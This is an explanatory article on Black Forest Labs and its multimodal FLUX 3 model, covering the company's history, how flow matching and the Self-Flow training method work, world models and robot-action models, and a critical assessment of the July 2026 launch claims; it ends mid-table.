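# Black Forest Labs and FLUX 3: from image generation to world models

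## Black Forest Labs before FLUX 3, and what a world model is

Black Forest Labs (BFL) is a German AI company based in Freiburg and San Francisco, best known for its FLUX image generators. On 23 July 2026 it opened Early Access to FLUX 3, a single network trained on images, video and sound together. The company's announcement, *FLUX 3*, presents the model as a step towards systems that perceive, predict and act. This raises the question of whether a network that makes convincing video also contains a usable model of the world and, if so, what people can use it for.

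### From latent diffusion to FLUX.2

The founders had worked together for years before starting the company. *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by the trade promotion agency Germany Trade & Invest, traces several of the ten founders to a research group at Heidelberg University and LMU Munich. Robin Rombach (now BFL's chief executive), Andreas Blattmann and others worked there with Professor Björn Ommer on latent diffusion, the method behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Rombach and part of the team then joined the British company Stability AI and left in early 2024.

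Black Forest Labs (BFL) launched on 1 August 2024, announcing a seed round of $31 million led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and releasing FLUX.1, a family of three models that turn text into images (Black Forest Labs, 2024). The strongest model was available only through BFL and its hosting partners. The other two had open weights, meaning anyone could download their parameters, though one had a non-commercial licence. In the company's own tests, about 800 people compared images from FLUX.1 and its competitors. According to *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the two larger FLUX.1 models came first and second for visual quality, while a rival called Ideogram beat both at rendering text. The same two FLUX.1 models also held the top two places on the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models.

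Black Forest Labs was already planning video models when it launched. In the last section of its launch post, headed "Up Next: SOTA Text-to-Video for All", the company describes its image models as a foundation for a coming set of video generators. SOTA is short for "state of the art", though heise online's *Black Forest Labs*, a German news report on the launch, took it for the product's name. The founders had worked on video before, and the post lists Stable Video Diffusion among their earlier projects. But the company had no video model to show for nearly two years. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported FLUX 3's clips with sound as a first for the company.

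In between, the company kept to still images. FLUX.1 Kontext edits pictures, for example by placing the same character against a new background, as *More Consistent Characters and Styles* describes. FLUX.2, released on 25 November 2025, can combine up to ten reference pictures into a new one. It pairs an image-generating network with a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) from the French company Mistral. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), the Mistral model supplies knowledge of the world, and the image network captures spatial relationships and material properties.

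Six days later, Black Forest Labs announced a $300 million funding round at a valuation of $3.25 billion, including the new money. Sifted's *German AI startup Black Forest Labs raises $300m Series B* (2025) put the total raised at more than $450 million. The two announced rounds add up to $331 million, so roughly $120 million must have come from elsewhere. Germany Trade & Invest mentions an interim financing that the company deliberately did not publicize.

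FLUX 3's move into video is not a change of direction, because BFL promised video on the day it launched, but its move into robotics is new. The 2024 post describes the company's field as "generative media" and doesn't mention robotics. By December 2025, Black Forest Labs' *Laying the Foundations for Visual Intelligence* (2025) had widened the aim to models that unify visual perception, generation, memory and reasoning, but it still didn't include action. BFL now calls work on physical machines a natural extension of its roadmap "rather than a change in direction". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic*, an account of its work with the robotics company mimic, defends this on the technical grounds that one network can serve both purposes. That may well be true, but it doesn't make robotics part of the plan BFL announced in 2024.

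### How noise becomes a picture

An image generator of this kind learns by removing noise from pictures. During training, software compresses a real picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the "latent" in latent diffusion, then mixes in random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy grid and a caption, and estimates how the numbers should change to get back towards the picture. After training on a great many pictures, it does this well even when the input is nearly all noise.

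To make a new picture, the user supplies a caption, such as "a hand pushes a cup across a table", and the software supplies a grid of random numbers, or noise. The network estimates which direction to shift the numbers, the software shifts them slightly that way, and the cycle repeats. A vague layout gradually becomes a hand, a cup and a table, and a separate decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. Some products let users adjust the number of cycles, or steps. Black Forest Labs shows the same design made with one version of FLUX.2 in 6, 20 and 50 steps. In that example, more steps make the lettering more accurate but take longer. The FLUX models use a variant of this training called flow matching, in which the route from noise to picture is a straight line.

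The network works on tokens, which are small pieces of the input. A token might be a patch of a compressed image, a patch from a later video frame, or a short slice of audio. The network's layers pass information between tokens, so the patch showing the cup in a late frame can depend on where the hand was at the start. Most of the tokens in a clip are image patches. Black Forest Labs says sound makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p clip.

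The same procedure can continue an existing video. *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from mimic and its academic partners, uses an open video model from the chipmaker NVIDIA this way. The model receives clean tokens for five opening frames and noisy tokens for the frames to come. If the opening frames show a hand closing in on a cup, removing the noise from the remaining tokens produces a continuation, perhaps one in which the cup slides away.

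A network like this is expensive to train, and other programs can reuse much of what it contains, so engineers treat it as a backbone, a large pretrained network on which they build several specialised models. They retrain the backbone for some of these models, and for others they leave it unchanged and use its representation, the internal features it computes from an input. For example, as the backbone predicts the cup's next second, a small add-on that reads those features might be able to extract the motion of the hand, and from that a command for a robot arm.

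### Two meanings of "world model"

In its strict sense, a world model answers what-if questions. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, a tutorial for roboticists, define it as a model that predicts the next observation, or the next state, under a candidate action, usually starting from the current observation. As a probability, with the bar standing for "given":

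p(next observation | current observation, action)

For the cup, the current observation is a camera image of it standing on the table with a hand beside it. The action is a push with a particular height, direction and force. The prediction is an image of the scene a moment later. A push near the base slides the cup, while a push near the rim with the same direction and force may knock it over. A world model has to predict both outcomes from the same starting image, based on the action.

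The idea of a world model is much older than video generators. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey, traces it to a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the term often still means little more than a learned rule for predicting the next state from the current state and an action, together with a predictor of the reward.

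A world model can predict the cup's position and speed, or a set of internal features that are never turned into pixels, instead of a picture. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a model that predicts raw images must also predict lighting and texture that don't affect the cup's path. But the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) argues that video keeps spatial and interaction detail that a compact state discards.

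How exact the action has to be is less settled than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues rank the options from concrete to abstract, starting with motor commands for a particular robot, followed by controls such as moving a camera, then "latent actions", and finally instructions in ordinary language. Latent actions are compact descriptions of what changed between frames, which a network infers from unlabelled video. If language counts, a text-to-video model that receives a picture of the cup and the words "push the cup" is already a world model of a sort. But the words don't specify how high or how hard to push, so a video of the cup sliding and a video of it toppling are both acceptable, and there is little to check either against.

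The looser sense of "world model" leaves out the action. In December 2023 the American video-generation company Runway applied the term to any AI system that builds an internal picture of an environment and can use it to simulate what might happen there next. Runway's *Introducing General World Models* (2023) counted Gen-2, the company's video generator at the time, as a very early and limited example. BFL uses the term in much the same way. In its account of the mimic project, BFL argues that a video looks wrong if contact, motion or weight is wrong, so training on realistic video forces a network to learn how things behave.

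The weak point in that argument is the assumption that a video that looks right is physically correct. A viewer who sees a cup slide to a halt can't tell whether it should have slid ten centimetres further. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes general video generators, which aim at plausible content, from video world models, which learn how the state of a scene evolves. But the survey also includes "passive" world models, which predict from observations without any action as input. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey on robot manipulation, also finds that the definition is unsettled. It cites NVIDIA for a definition centred on generating physically faithful video, and the researcher Danijar Hafner and colleagues for one centred on action.

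BFL and its own partner use the term "world model" differently. Pai and colleagues use "world models" as another name for action-conditioned video models, but say that the video model in their robot system is not action-conditioned. BFL replaces that video model with FLUX 3, keeps the general design, and describes the result as decoding actions from a "learned world model". Each uses the term correctly as it understands it, but someone who reads both texts could easily believe that FLUX 3 predicts the results of chosen actions. The strict sense is better for judging such claims because it can be tested by keeping the starting image, changing the push, and comparing the predictions with a real cup.

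### Clips, simulations and actions

A video model can be used to edit pixels, simulate environments, or predict how to interact with an environment to reach a goal. *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), Black Forest Labs' report on its robot-control model, divides the uses in nearly the same way.

| Purpose | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a clip | A picture of the cup and a line of text | A video of a hand pushing it | Viewers find it convincing |
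| Simulating | A picture of the cup and one specific push | The scene after that push | A real cup does the same |
| Choosing actions | Camera images and a goal, such as "move the cup to the tray" | Movements for a robot | The cup ends up on the tray |

Doing well at one of these does not guarantee doing well at another. A clip in which the cup slides twice as far as it should can still be a good clip, even though it fails as a simulation. A robot can get by with mediocre predictions if it looks again often enough. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA robot model called DreamZero that works this way. After each short run of movements, the system replaces its predicted frames with the frames the cameras recorded, which keeps small errors from piling up.

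A program can use a world model to choose actions, for example by simulating twenty pushes and carrying out the one that leaves the cup nearest the tray. Developers can also test a robot's control software in the simulator. Another option is to use generated video as training material, as in *DreamGen*, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites. But as Zhang and colleagues stress, a world model controls nothing on its own, so something else has to propose the pushes and pick one. A video generator also needs more than better clips to become this kind of simulator. *World Model for Robot Learning* describes researchers adapting video generators to respond to actions. Besides realism, it lists consistency with the action and stability over long stretches as requirements for robot use.

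### Two routes to a robot policy

An action policy is a program that chooses a robot's movements based on camera images, the robot's state and an instruction. Developers now build these policies on two kinds of pretrained network.

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a network pretrained on images and text from the web and training it on robot demonstrations to output movements. The web data covers what a cup looks like and what people call it, but the model has to learn from the robot data what happens when something pushes the cup.

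Developers make a world action model (WAM) by training a video model to predict future video together with the robot's movements. When instructed to move the cup to the tray, the WAM produces the movements to push it and a short video of the cup sliding there.

The case for WAMs is that video contains information that still images lack. *LaLa-World* (2026) also uses the example of a cup. People who want to move one can imagine the action, the cup's path and where it will end up, whereas a VLA predicts only the action. Ye and colleagues note that a VLA can move a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned to recognise her from web data and learned the movement from robot data, but it fails to untie a shoelace if nobody demonstrated that skill. In their own tests on real robots, DreamZero made more than twice the average task progress of leading VLAs in new environments and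 on new tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that joint training still needs robot recordings with action labels, which are far scarcer than ordinary video, and that the goals of generating good video and moving precisely may conflict.

Ye and colleagues split the joint prediction into two parts. The model predicts the video, then works out which movements would produce it, a step called inverse dynamics. In the cup example, the model predicts a video of the cup sliding to the tray and works out the push from that. Mimic calls its version a video-action model. Ye and colleagues prefer "world action model" because a later system might predict touch or force instead of video, and they include mimic's work in this category.

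The name invites a misunderstanding, though. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the joint form of a WAM is:

p(future observations, actions | current observation, instruction)

The action is now to the left of the bar, so the model produces it, whereas a strict world model takes it as input. A WAM of this form can propose a push and show the cup arriving at the tray, but a user can't specify a push at the rim and see what it would do. A high success rate on robot tasks therefore shows that the model chooses actions well, but is only indirect evidence that it could simulate other actions.

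## Self-Flow, the training method behind FLUX 3

A robot policy built on a video model works from the features the network computes while it predicts. In discussing its own robot work, Black Forest Labs (BFL) argues that these features have to be usable as well as accurate. A network may have learned how a pushed cup behaves, but if its features don't separate the push from the slide, a small add-on gets no more out of them than out of the raw camera images. In March 2026, four months before FLUX 3, BFL published Self-Flow, a training method intended to improve the output and the features together. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which adds a second task to flow matching. BFL describes FLUX 3 as the scaled-up version of Self-Flow.

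### Flow matching in equations

Write x₀ for the clean data, such as the grid of numbers that stands for a compressed picture, and x₁ for a grid of the same size filled with random noise. A number t between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t rises, every number in the grid moves in a straight line, at constant speed, from its clean value to its noise value. This velocity is x₁ − x₀. The network f receives the mixture and the value of t, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the true velocity. With E for the average over pictures, noise and values of t, the loss is:

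L_gen = E ‖f(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

For example, if one number in the grid has a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1, then at t = 0.3 the mixture is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, and the velocity is −3. If the network outputs exactly −3, the clean value can be recovered as 1.1 − 0.3 × (−3) = 2. The network usually can't be that exact, because many different pictures could have produced the same noisy grid, and its best output is an average over them. Generation therefore takes many small steps from t = 1 back to t = 0.

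A network can do well on this loss without recognising much. Standard flow matching adds the same amount of noise to every token, and Chefer and colleagues argue that the network can often remove it using local detail alone. For example, a patch on the rim of a cup sits next to patches that continue the same edge and colour, so the network can denoise it by blending information from them, even if none of its features represents a cup.

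### Borrowing features from another network

The usual remedy is to use features from a network whose training did depend on recognising things. REPA, the best-known method of this kind, uses a frozen image encoder, usually DINOv2, which turns pictures into features and can't generate anything. During training, both networks process the same picture, and an extra loss falls as the features in one of the generator's layers become more similar to the encoder's. An encoder with only 86 million parameters can improve a much larger generator this way.

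Chefer and colleagues found that REPA produced worse images when they swapped in stronger encoders from the same family and kept the rest of the setup the same. Image quality was best with the weakest encoder, DINOv2-B, and worst with the most capable, DINOv3-H+. The researchers suggest that the generator becomes tied to fixed features suited to a different purpose, but the experiment doesn't establish that cause.

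In SRA (Self-Representation Alignment), a 2025 method revisited in *From SRA to Self-Flow* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the generator supplies its own target, so no outside encoder is needed. The network being trained receives a noisy picture, while a slowly updated copy of the network receives a cleaner version. The loss then pulls features from an early layer of the network towards features from a later layer of the copy. Self-Flow has the same basic arrangement and differs mainly in how it adds the noise.

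### Two noise levels in one picture

For each training example, Self-Flow draws two noise levels, t and s, from the same distribution. It also draws a random mask, which includes each token independently with a fixed probability of at most one half. Tokens in the mask get noise level s, and the others get t. Chefer and colleagues call this Dual-Timestep Scheduling. They set the probability to 0.25 for images and 0.5 for audio, but only 0.1 for video because successive frames repeat much of the same content.

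The Self-Flow paper also tests two cruder ways of mixing noise levels. One turns some tokens into pure noise, and the other, called diffusion forcing, draws a separate level for every token. Both made the pictures substantially worse. According to the paper, this is because generation always starts from a grid in which every token is equally noisy, and a network trained on those mixtures rarely gets such grids in training. Self-Flow uses only two levels, both drawn from the usual distribution, so each token still gets light and heavy noise in the usual proportions.

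The network being trained, called the student, receives the mixed grid. The teacher is a running average of the student's past weights. At each step, its new weights are 99.99% the old teacher's and 0.01% the current student's, so it changes slowly. The teacher receives the same picture and noise, but with every token at the lower of the two noise levels.

Suppose a picture has four tokens, the draws are t = 0.3 and s = 0.8, and the mask contains only the third token. Each token in the table is a single number, but real tokens in the image experiments hold between 16 and 768 numbers.

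| Token | Clean value | Noise value | Student's noise level | Student's input | Teacher's input | True velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim of the cup | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| Handle | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −3.0 |
| Hand | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 2.0 |
| Table | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.0 |

The two inputs differ only at the hand. The student's value is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.60, which is mostly noise and has the wrong sign. The teacher's value is 0.7 × (−1.0) + 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.40, which is much closer to the true value of −1.0. The student has to output the velocities of all four tokens and also produce features that match the teacher's. The hand's own token is little help, so the student's best clues to the hand are the rim, the handle and the table. If the draws had been swapped, with t = 0.8 and s = 0.3, the teacher's input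 would have been the same, but the student would have received a clear token for the hand and noisy tokens for the other three.

The feature loss compares a layer about 30% of the way through the student with a layer about 70% of the way through the teacher. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A small projection network h first converts the student's features:

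L_rep = −E cos(h(student features), teacher features)

The complete loss adds this to the flow matching loss:

L = L_gen + γ·L_rep

The weight γ is 0.8 throughout the paper. If the squared velocity error averages 0.50 and the cosine similarity 0.60, the total is 0.50 − 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.02. Raising the similarity to 0.70 at the same velocity error lowers the total to −0.06, so improving the student's features reduces the total even when its denoising stays the same. Training adjusts the student directly, and the teacher changes only through the running average. After training, generation works as in ordinary flow matching, with one noise level for the whole grid. Chefer and colleagues use the averaged copy for their evaluations.

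### Results on pictures, video and sound

Chefer and colleagues compared Self-Flow with plain flow matching, SRA and alignment with an outside encoder. One test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The others used 20 million captioned images, 6 million videos and a million ten-second audio clips. Most of the networks had about 625 million parameters and followed the design of FLUX.2.

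The main measure for images is FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image-recognition network encodes them. FVD (Fréchet video distance) does the same with a video network, so it also accounts for motion, and FAD (Fréchet audio distance) uses an audio network. Lower is better for all three.

| Training method | ImageNet, FID | Text-to-image, FID | Video, FVD | Audio, FAD |
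|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 8.3 | 4.08 | 50.95 | 148.9 |
| SRA | 7.27 | 3.70 | 49.75 | 147.2 |
| Outside encoder | 5.89 | 3.92 | 49.59 | 148.9 |
| Self-Flow | 5.70 | 3.61 | 47.81 | 145.6 |

The outside encoder is DINOv2 for pictures and video and a music encoder called MERT for audio. On ImageNet, plain flow matching was trained for 7 million steps and the other methods for 4 million.

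The ImageNet result is the least certain. Self-Flow needed about 3 million steps to overtake REPA, and REPA still had the better inception score, a measure of how recognisable and varied the pictures are. Chefer and colleagues report their figures without guidance, a common technique that pushes the output more strongly towards the requested category or caption. With guidance, Jiang and colleagues found REPA slightly ahead, with an FID of 1.42 to Self-Flow's 1.47. But ImageNet favours REPA, because DINOv2's training data included ImageNet and many web pictures chosen for their similarity to it.

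On captioned images, Self-Flow reached REPA's quality about 2.8 times faster and kept improving after REPA had levelled off. It also scored better than REPA when quality was measured with DINOv2 features, which REPA trains its generator to match. However, SRA achieved most of the same gain over plain flow matching, lowering FID by 0.38 points compared with Self-Flow's 0.47.

On video, SRA closes less than half of the gap, so the mixed noise levels seem to matter more there. Outside encoders also work poorly on video. DINOv2, which was trained on still images, improved FVD slightly. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, had a worse FVD than plain flow matching (53.55 against 50.95), and so did Depth Anything 3, which estimates distances in a scene. Chefer and colleagues suspect that relations over time are harder to learn than relations within a picture, so a mismatch between the encoder's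 training objective and the generator's does more damage. Black Forest Labs wants one network for several kinds of data, so these video results are a stronger reason to drop the outside encoder than a small lead on ImageNet.

The audio comparison gave Self-Flow a slight advantage in tuning. Chefer and colleagues tried several noise settings for every method and kept the best, but they also tried four masking probabilities for Self-Flow. Their plots of all the runs still show Self-Flow ahead across a wide range of settings.

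To test whether the benefit lasts in larger networks, the researchers trained text-to-image models with 290 million, 420 million, 625 million and 1 billion parameters. Self-Flow's lead over REPA grew with each increase in size, and its 625-million-parameter model outperformed REPA's 1-billion-parameter one. Getting better results from a smaller network is also useful for robots, because smaller networks respond faster. But the largest model is only about three and a half times the size of the smallest, so the results are limited evidence of how much bigger models would behave.

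### One network for three kinds of data

The experiment closest to FLUX 3 trained a single network on images, video and audio. Each kind of data had its own input and output layers, and all three shared the remaining weights. Chefer and colleagues ran it with five weightings of the three losses. Self-Flow beat plain flow matching on every measure in every run, by 3% to 9% on image FID and 4% to 9% on video FVD. The improvement on audio was 0.2% to 3%, which is too small to notice in some runs.

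Sharing a network seems to reduce video quality. The best FVD among these mixed runs was 58, against 47.81 for the network trained on video alone. The two setups aren't matched closely enough to measure the effect exactly, but Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that the three kinds of data have to share the network's capacity.

The researchers then trained networks to produce video and its soundtrack together from an opening picture. After the same amount of this further training, networks that had already trained on all three kinds of data made better video than networks that had trained only on video. This gives some support to BFL's belief that sight and sound are worth learning together. The training method mattered more, however, since a video-only network trained with Self-Flow did better than a mixed one trained with plain flow matching.

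### Where the improvement comes from

Chefer and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time on ImageNet. Removing the feature loss raised FID by more than 4 points, while removing only the mixed noise levels raised it by more than 1 point. Keeping the two noise levels within 0.2 of each other was nearly as bad as not mixing them at all, so the difference has to be large. Replacing cosine similarity with a plain difference between features made training unstable. Small changes to the default choice of layers mattered little, but a very shallow teacher layer or a deep student layer hurt the results. Most of the gain therefore comes from the feature loss, an idea Self-Flow shares with SRA, and a smaller part comes from its new way of adding noise.

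Researchers disagree about why the new noise helps. Chefer and colleagues say the student learns to use clean tokens to work out noisy ones. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a smaller ImageNet model by blocking attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, wherever two tokens had different noise levels, so the student could no longer do this. The pictures should have got worse if the original explanation were right, but they didn't. After 800,000 steps, the FID was 25.06 with the block and 25.19 without it.

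Jiang and colleagues conclude that the mixture works as data augmentation, giving the network more varied training examples from the same pictures. But their result depends on the masking probability. At one half, the block raised FID from 24.39 to 38.19, which they attribute to the network never training on whole pictures. When a quarter of each training batch consisted of ordinary, evenly noised pictures, FID fell to 24.15. For still images, this is good evidence against the original explanation. They didn't test the quality of the features, or video, where Self-Flow's noise seems to contribute most.

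Self-Flow improves the network's features less than the paper's emphasis suggests. The standard check is linear probing, in which researchers freeze the network and train a very simple classifier to name the object in a picture from one layer's features. Chefer and colleagues report clear gains in the early and middle layers, but Wu, Wang and Wei (2026) point out in *Representation by Design in Generation* that the best layer improved by only about one percentage point.

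Wu and colleagues then extended Self-Flow with one token that represents the whole picture. They made two differently noised versions of each picture and trained the student's whole-picture token in one version to match the teacher's in the other. Probing accuracy on the ordinary picture tokens rose from 60.0% to 70.1%, while FID worsened slightly, from 5.12 to 5.26. So a network can learn considerably better features than it does with Self-Flow and still make pictures of about the same quality.

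Probing tests how well a model names objects, not how well it follows their motion, so a one-point gain doesn't rule out a larger benefit for robots. The benefit also depends on which layers a robot policy uses. Judging by the probing results, an add-on that uses only the best layer would gain little. One that uses the whole network, as the action module in FLUX-mimic does, could also benefit from the early and middle layers.

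### The robot test

Chefer and colleagues tested the features on robot control more directly. They took two versions of the 625-million-parameter mixed network, one trained with Self-Flow and one with plain flow matching, and trained both further on 73,500 episodes from RT-1, a dataset of real robot demonstrations. Each network learned to jointly predict 49 video frames and six robot actions from a starting image and an instruction. Each action is a list of seven numbers, one of which controls the gripper. Predicting actions along with video makes both networks world action models, so the test measures how well they choose movements.

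Chefer and colleagues evaluated the network in SIMPLER, a simulator for testing policies trained on real robots. The network received an image of the scene and predicted the video and the six actions. The simulator carried out all six, then the network received a new image and predicted again. They repeated the evaluation every 10,000 training steps, up to 100,000.

After 30,000 steps, the Self-Flow version was ahead on all four groups of tasks. The plain version never succeeded at opening a drawer and putting something in it. By 100,000 steps, the two were about equal at picking up a drinks can and at opening or closing a drawer. Self-Flow kept a clear lead only in placing one object near another and in the two-stage drawer task. Chefer and colleagues take this as a sign that Self-Flow's features help with complex visual reasoning. That would fit their argument about local detail, since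 moving a can next to an apple depends on where both are.

The hardest tasks also had the fewest trials. Each round of evaluation included 15 attempts at picking up the can and 18 with drawers, but only 10 at placing objects near each other and 7 at the two-stage task. Each version made 14 attempts at the two-stage task over two rounds, so one extra success changes the rate by about seven percentage points. The lead throughout training is more convincing than any single figure. Both versions came from the same laboratory and share a design, so the test doesn't show how Self-Flow compares with other robot models.

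Self-Flow reached a given success rate in half the training steps in this experiment, and Black Forest Labs infers that a robot needs less data to learn a task. But both versions trained on the same 73,500 episodes, so the result shows only that Self-Flow needed fewer passes over the same recordings. To test whether it needs fewer recordings, the experiment would have had to vary the number of episodes.

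### From the paper to FLUX 3

Each training step takes more compute with Self-Flow, because the teacher also has to process every example. REPA runs a second network too, but a much smaller one. Chefer and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for the extra compute. They also say the distribution of noise levels needs tuning, since it determines how different the clean and noisy tokens are. In their text-to-image test, a better distribution helped both methods, but Self-Flow gained much more than REPA.

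The larger uncertainty is how far the results carry over to FLUX 3. The paper's largest model has 4 billion parameters, and the paper evaluates it mainly by comparing sample pictures and videos, with lettering as the main example. The video experiments used 45 frames at 192p, whereas FLUX 3 makes clips of up to 20 seconds and Black Forest Labs (BFL) tested it at 720p. In its launch post, BFL wrote only that FLUX 3 "builds on Self-Flow" with much more computing power and data, and promised further technical details.

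A later paper from mimic and the carmaker BMW gives some of the missing details. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) state that FLUX 3 is "trained with Self-Flow" and describe the same elements, including the two noise levels, the random mask and the averaged teacher. They write the loss as the flow matching loss plus a weighted feature loss, but don't give the weight, the masking probability or the size of the network. They chose FLUX 3 as the backbone for their robot model partly because its training targets features as well as video. However, they didn't train a version of the robot model on a backbone without Self-Flow, so their results can't separate the effect of the method from that of FLUX 3's far larger training set.

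## The FLUX 3 release of July 2026

Much of what Black Forest Labs announced on 23 July 2026 was not available to customers that day. FLUX 3 could generate images, and video with sound, from text prompts or existing images and clips. Clips could last up to 20 seconds, and the company said they could be chained into sequences of several minutes with consistent characters. It also presented FLUX-mimic, a robot model built on FLUX 3 that Audi was testing.

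According to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3*, anyone could apply for Early Access to the video and action models, but BFL decided who got in. There was no public API through which customers' software could call the models. The image model was due some weeks later. A few companies were already testing FLUX 3, including the design platform Canva, the publisher Burda and the image-editing service Picsart.

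BFL gave no prices or service guarantees for FLUX 3. It published preference ratings comparing the model with rival video generators, but VentureBeat pointed out that the ratings were for a pre-release candidate and that BFL had left out its method and the number of raters.

### The argument for joint training

Black Forest Labs describes images, video and sound as projections of one underlying reality, each recorded by a sensor that loses some of the information. According to Le Fil IA's *Construire l'intelligence visuelle* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a podcast interview, co-founder Andreas Blattmann uses a thrown ball as an example. A photo shows where the ball is at one moment, a video shows how it got there, and the sound of the impact reveals when it hit something, even if that happened out of view.

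BFL's argument depends on these records constraining each other. In its words, "the sound has to match the impact". A silent video of someone setting down a cup may not show whether the cup is paper or porcelain. A clink points to porcelain, and a porcelain cup should also slide less far than a paper one after the same push. A network that has to get the picture, movement and sound right together therefore has more evidence about what the cup is made of and how it will behave.

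This is plausible, but BFL's announcement contains no test of it. The accompanying chart compares Self-Flow with plain flow matching, so it measures the benefit of the training method. A test of joint training would compare FLUX 3 with a network of the same size trained on the same video without sound. The closest evidence, from the Self-Flow paper, is mixed.

BFL made the same argument for still images in October, crediting joint training on video and sound with helping a small image model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, make pictures that feel grounded in the real world. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that raters prefer the model to a larger FLUX.2 model. This result fits the argument, but the two models are a generation apart, so joint training is only one of several possible reasons for the improvement.

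BFL's account of its work with mimic also weakens the case for including sound in joint training. It describes audio as easy for a network to learn once the network has done the hard work of learning video. That implies that video helps with learning sound, but the argument for joint training also depends on sound helping with video, and BFL gives no measurement of that for FLUX 3.

The company's next goal is a single model that predicts what it perceives, what to do and what to say. FLUX 3 already takes language prompts and can produce spoken dialogue and lettering, but BFL doesn't present it as a model that reasons in text. Robin Rombach, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that true intelligence also means acting and learning from the results. As BFL describes it, FLUX 3 learns from recordings rather than from the results of its own actions.

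### What BFL disclosed about the training

Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 on tens of millions of hours of general video. To prepare the network for robotics, the company added hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, equivalent to between a fraction of one percent and about five percent of the general video. Much of this added footage presumably shows people, and video of a person's hand doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to copy the movement.

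Video prediction took more than 95% of the total compute, while sound makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p clip with audio. BFL presents the first figure as a sign that video is the hard part, but compute depends heavily on the number of tokens, and video has an enormous number of them, including many that show an unchanging wall or table. Neither figure measures how much the network learned from video or sound.

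Neither of BFL's two July posts gives the total amount of computing, the sources of the video or the number of parameters. *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a user's summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also notes that the parameter count is missing. That count matters to anyone planning to use FLUX 3 in a robot because it largely determines what hardware the network needs and how fast it can respond.

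### Adding actions to a video model

Black Forest Labs (BFL) regards a robot's movements as another partial record of the same reality that video and sound record. Like sound, movements take few numbers to describe and are closely tied to what the camera records. BFL therefore predicted that if a network already represents the physical events behind video and sound, teaching it to predict actions should disrupt it only briefly, while it learns how the new numbers relate to what it has already learned. Its video should then be as good as before.

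To check, BFL added action prediction to a large training run and asked people to rate the videos the network made from text alone and from a starting picture. Ratings fell by up to 10% at first. After 3,500 training steps, they had returned to their earlier level, and the network was also predicting actions. BFL's chart shows each rating only relative to its own starting point, so it doesn't show how good the videos were.

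The experiment supports BFL's narrow claim that learning actions did no lasting damage to video quality that raters could detect. Such damage was possible because a network can get worse at an old task when it learns a new one.

The experiment doesn't show that the network predicted actions well, because a network could recover its video quality while predicting actions poorly. BFL reports no success rate for this network, either on a real robot or in a simulator, and doesn't report how far the predicted movements were from the recorded ones.

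Video didn't improve either, as its ratings only returned to their earlier level. Rombach told VentureBeat that "each training modality strengthens the others" and that actions reveal causal relationships. If so, learning actions should eventually make the video better, for example by showing the network more precisely how a cup responds to a gripper. The experiment doesn't support his claim, but it doesn't refute it, because 3,500 steps may be too few for a benefit to appear and raters may not notice a small gain in physical accuracy.

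Even the narrow claim would be stronger with a comparison run. For example, the ratings could fall from 100 to 90 and return to 100, while an identical network that kept training only on video rose from 100 to 103 over the same period. Learning actions would then have lowered the final rating by three points, despite the full recovery on the chart. BFL mentions no such comparison. It also doesn't give the share of training examples that included actions, and a very small share would be unlikely to do lasting harm.

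BFL concludes from the recovery that video generation and action prediction don't need separate foundations. One network can evidently do both, but that doesn't show whether it uses the same knowledge for each. Researchers could investigate this by comparing how quickly a video-trained network and an untrained one learn the same robot task.

The experiment also leaves open whether FLUX 3 is a world model in the strict sense. BFL says the network had to accept actions as inputs as well as produce them as outputs, so researchers might in principle have been able to specify a movement, such as a push at the rim of the cup, and see whether the predicted video changed to match. However, BFL reports only the video ratings.

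It is also unclear whether the version of FLUX 3 made available to customers in July was trained to predict actions. The summary line of the press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3, A New Multimodal Frontier Model* (2026), lists action prediction among the jointly trained abilities. The blog announcement of the same day lists only images, video and audio. It describes two separate routes to robot control: building action prediction into FLUX 3 itself, and training specialised models on top of the video network. FLUX-mimic takes the second route.

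### The launch plan and what followed

In July, Black Forest Labs promised four product lines over the following "weeks and months", each after a period of early access.

| Line | What it was for | Planned access |
|---|---|---|
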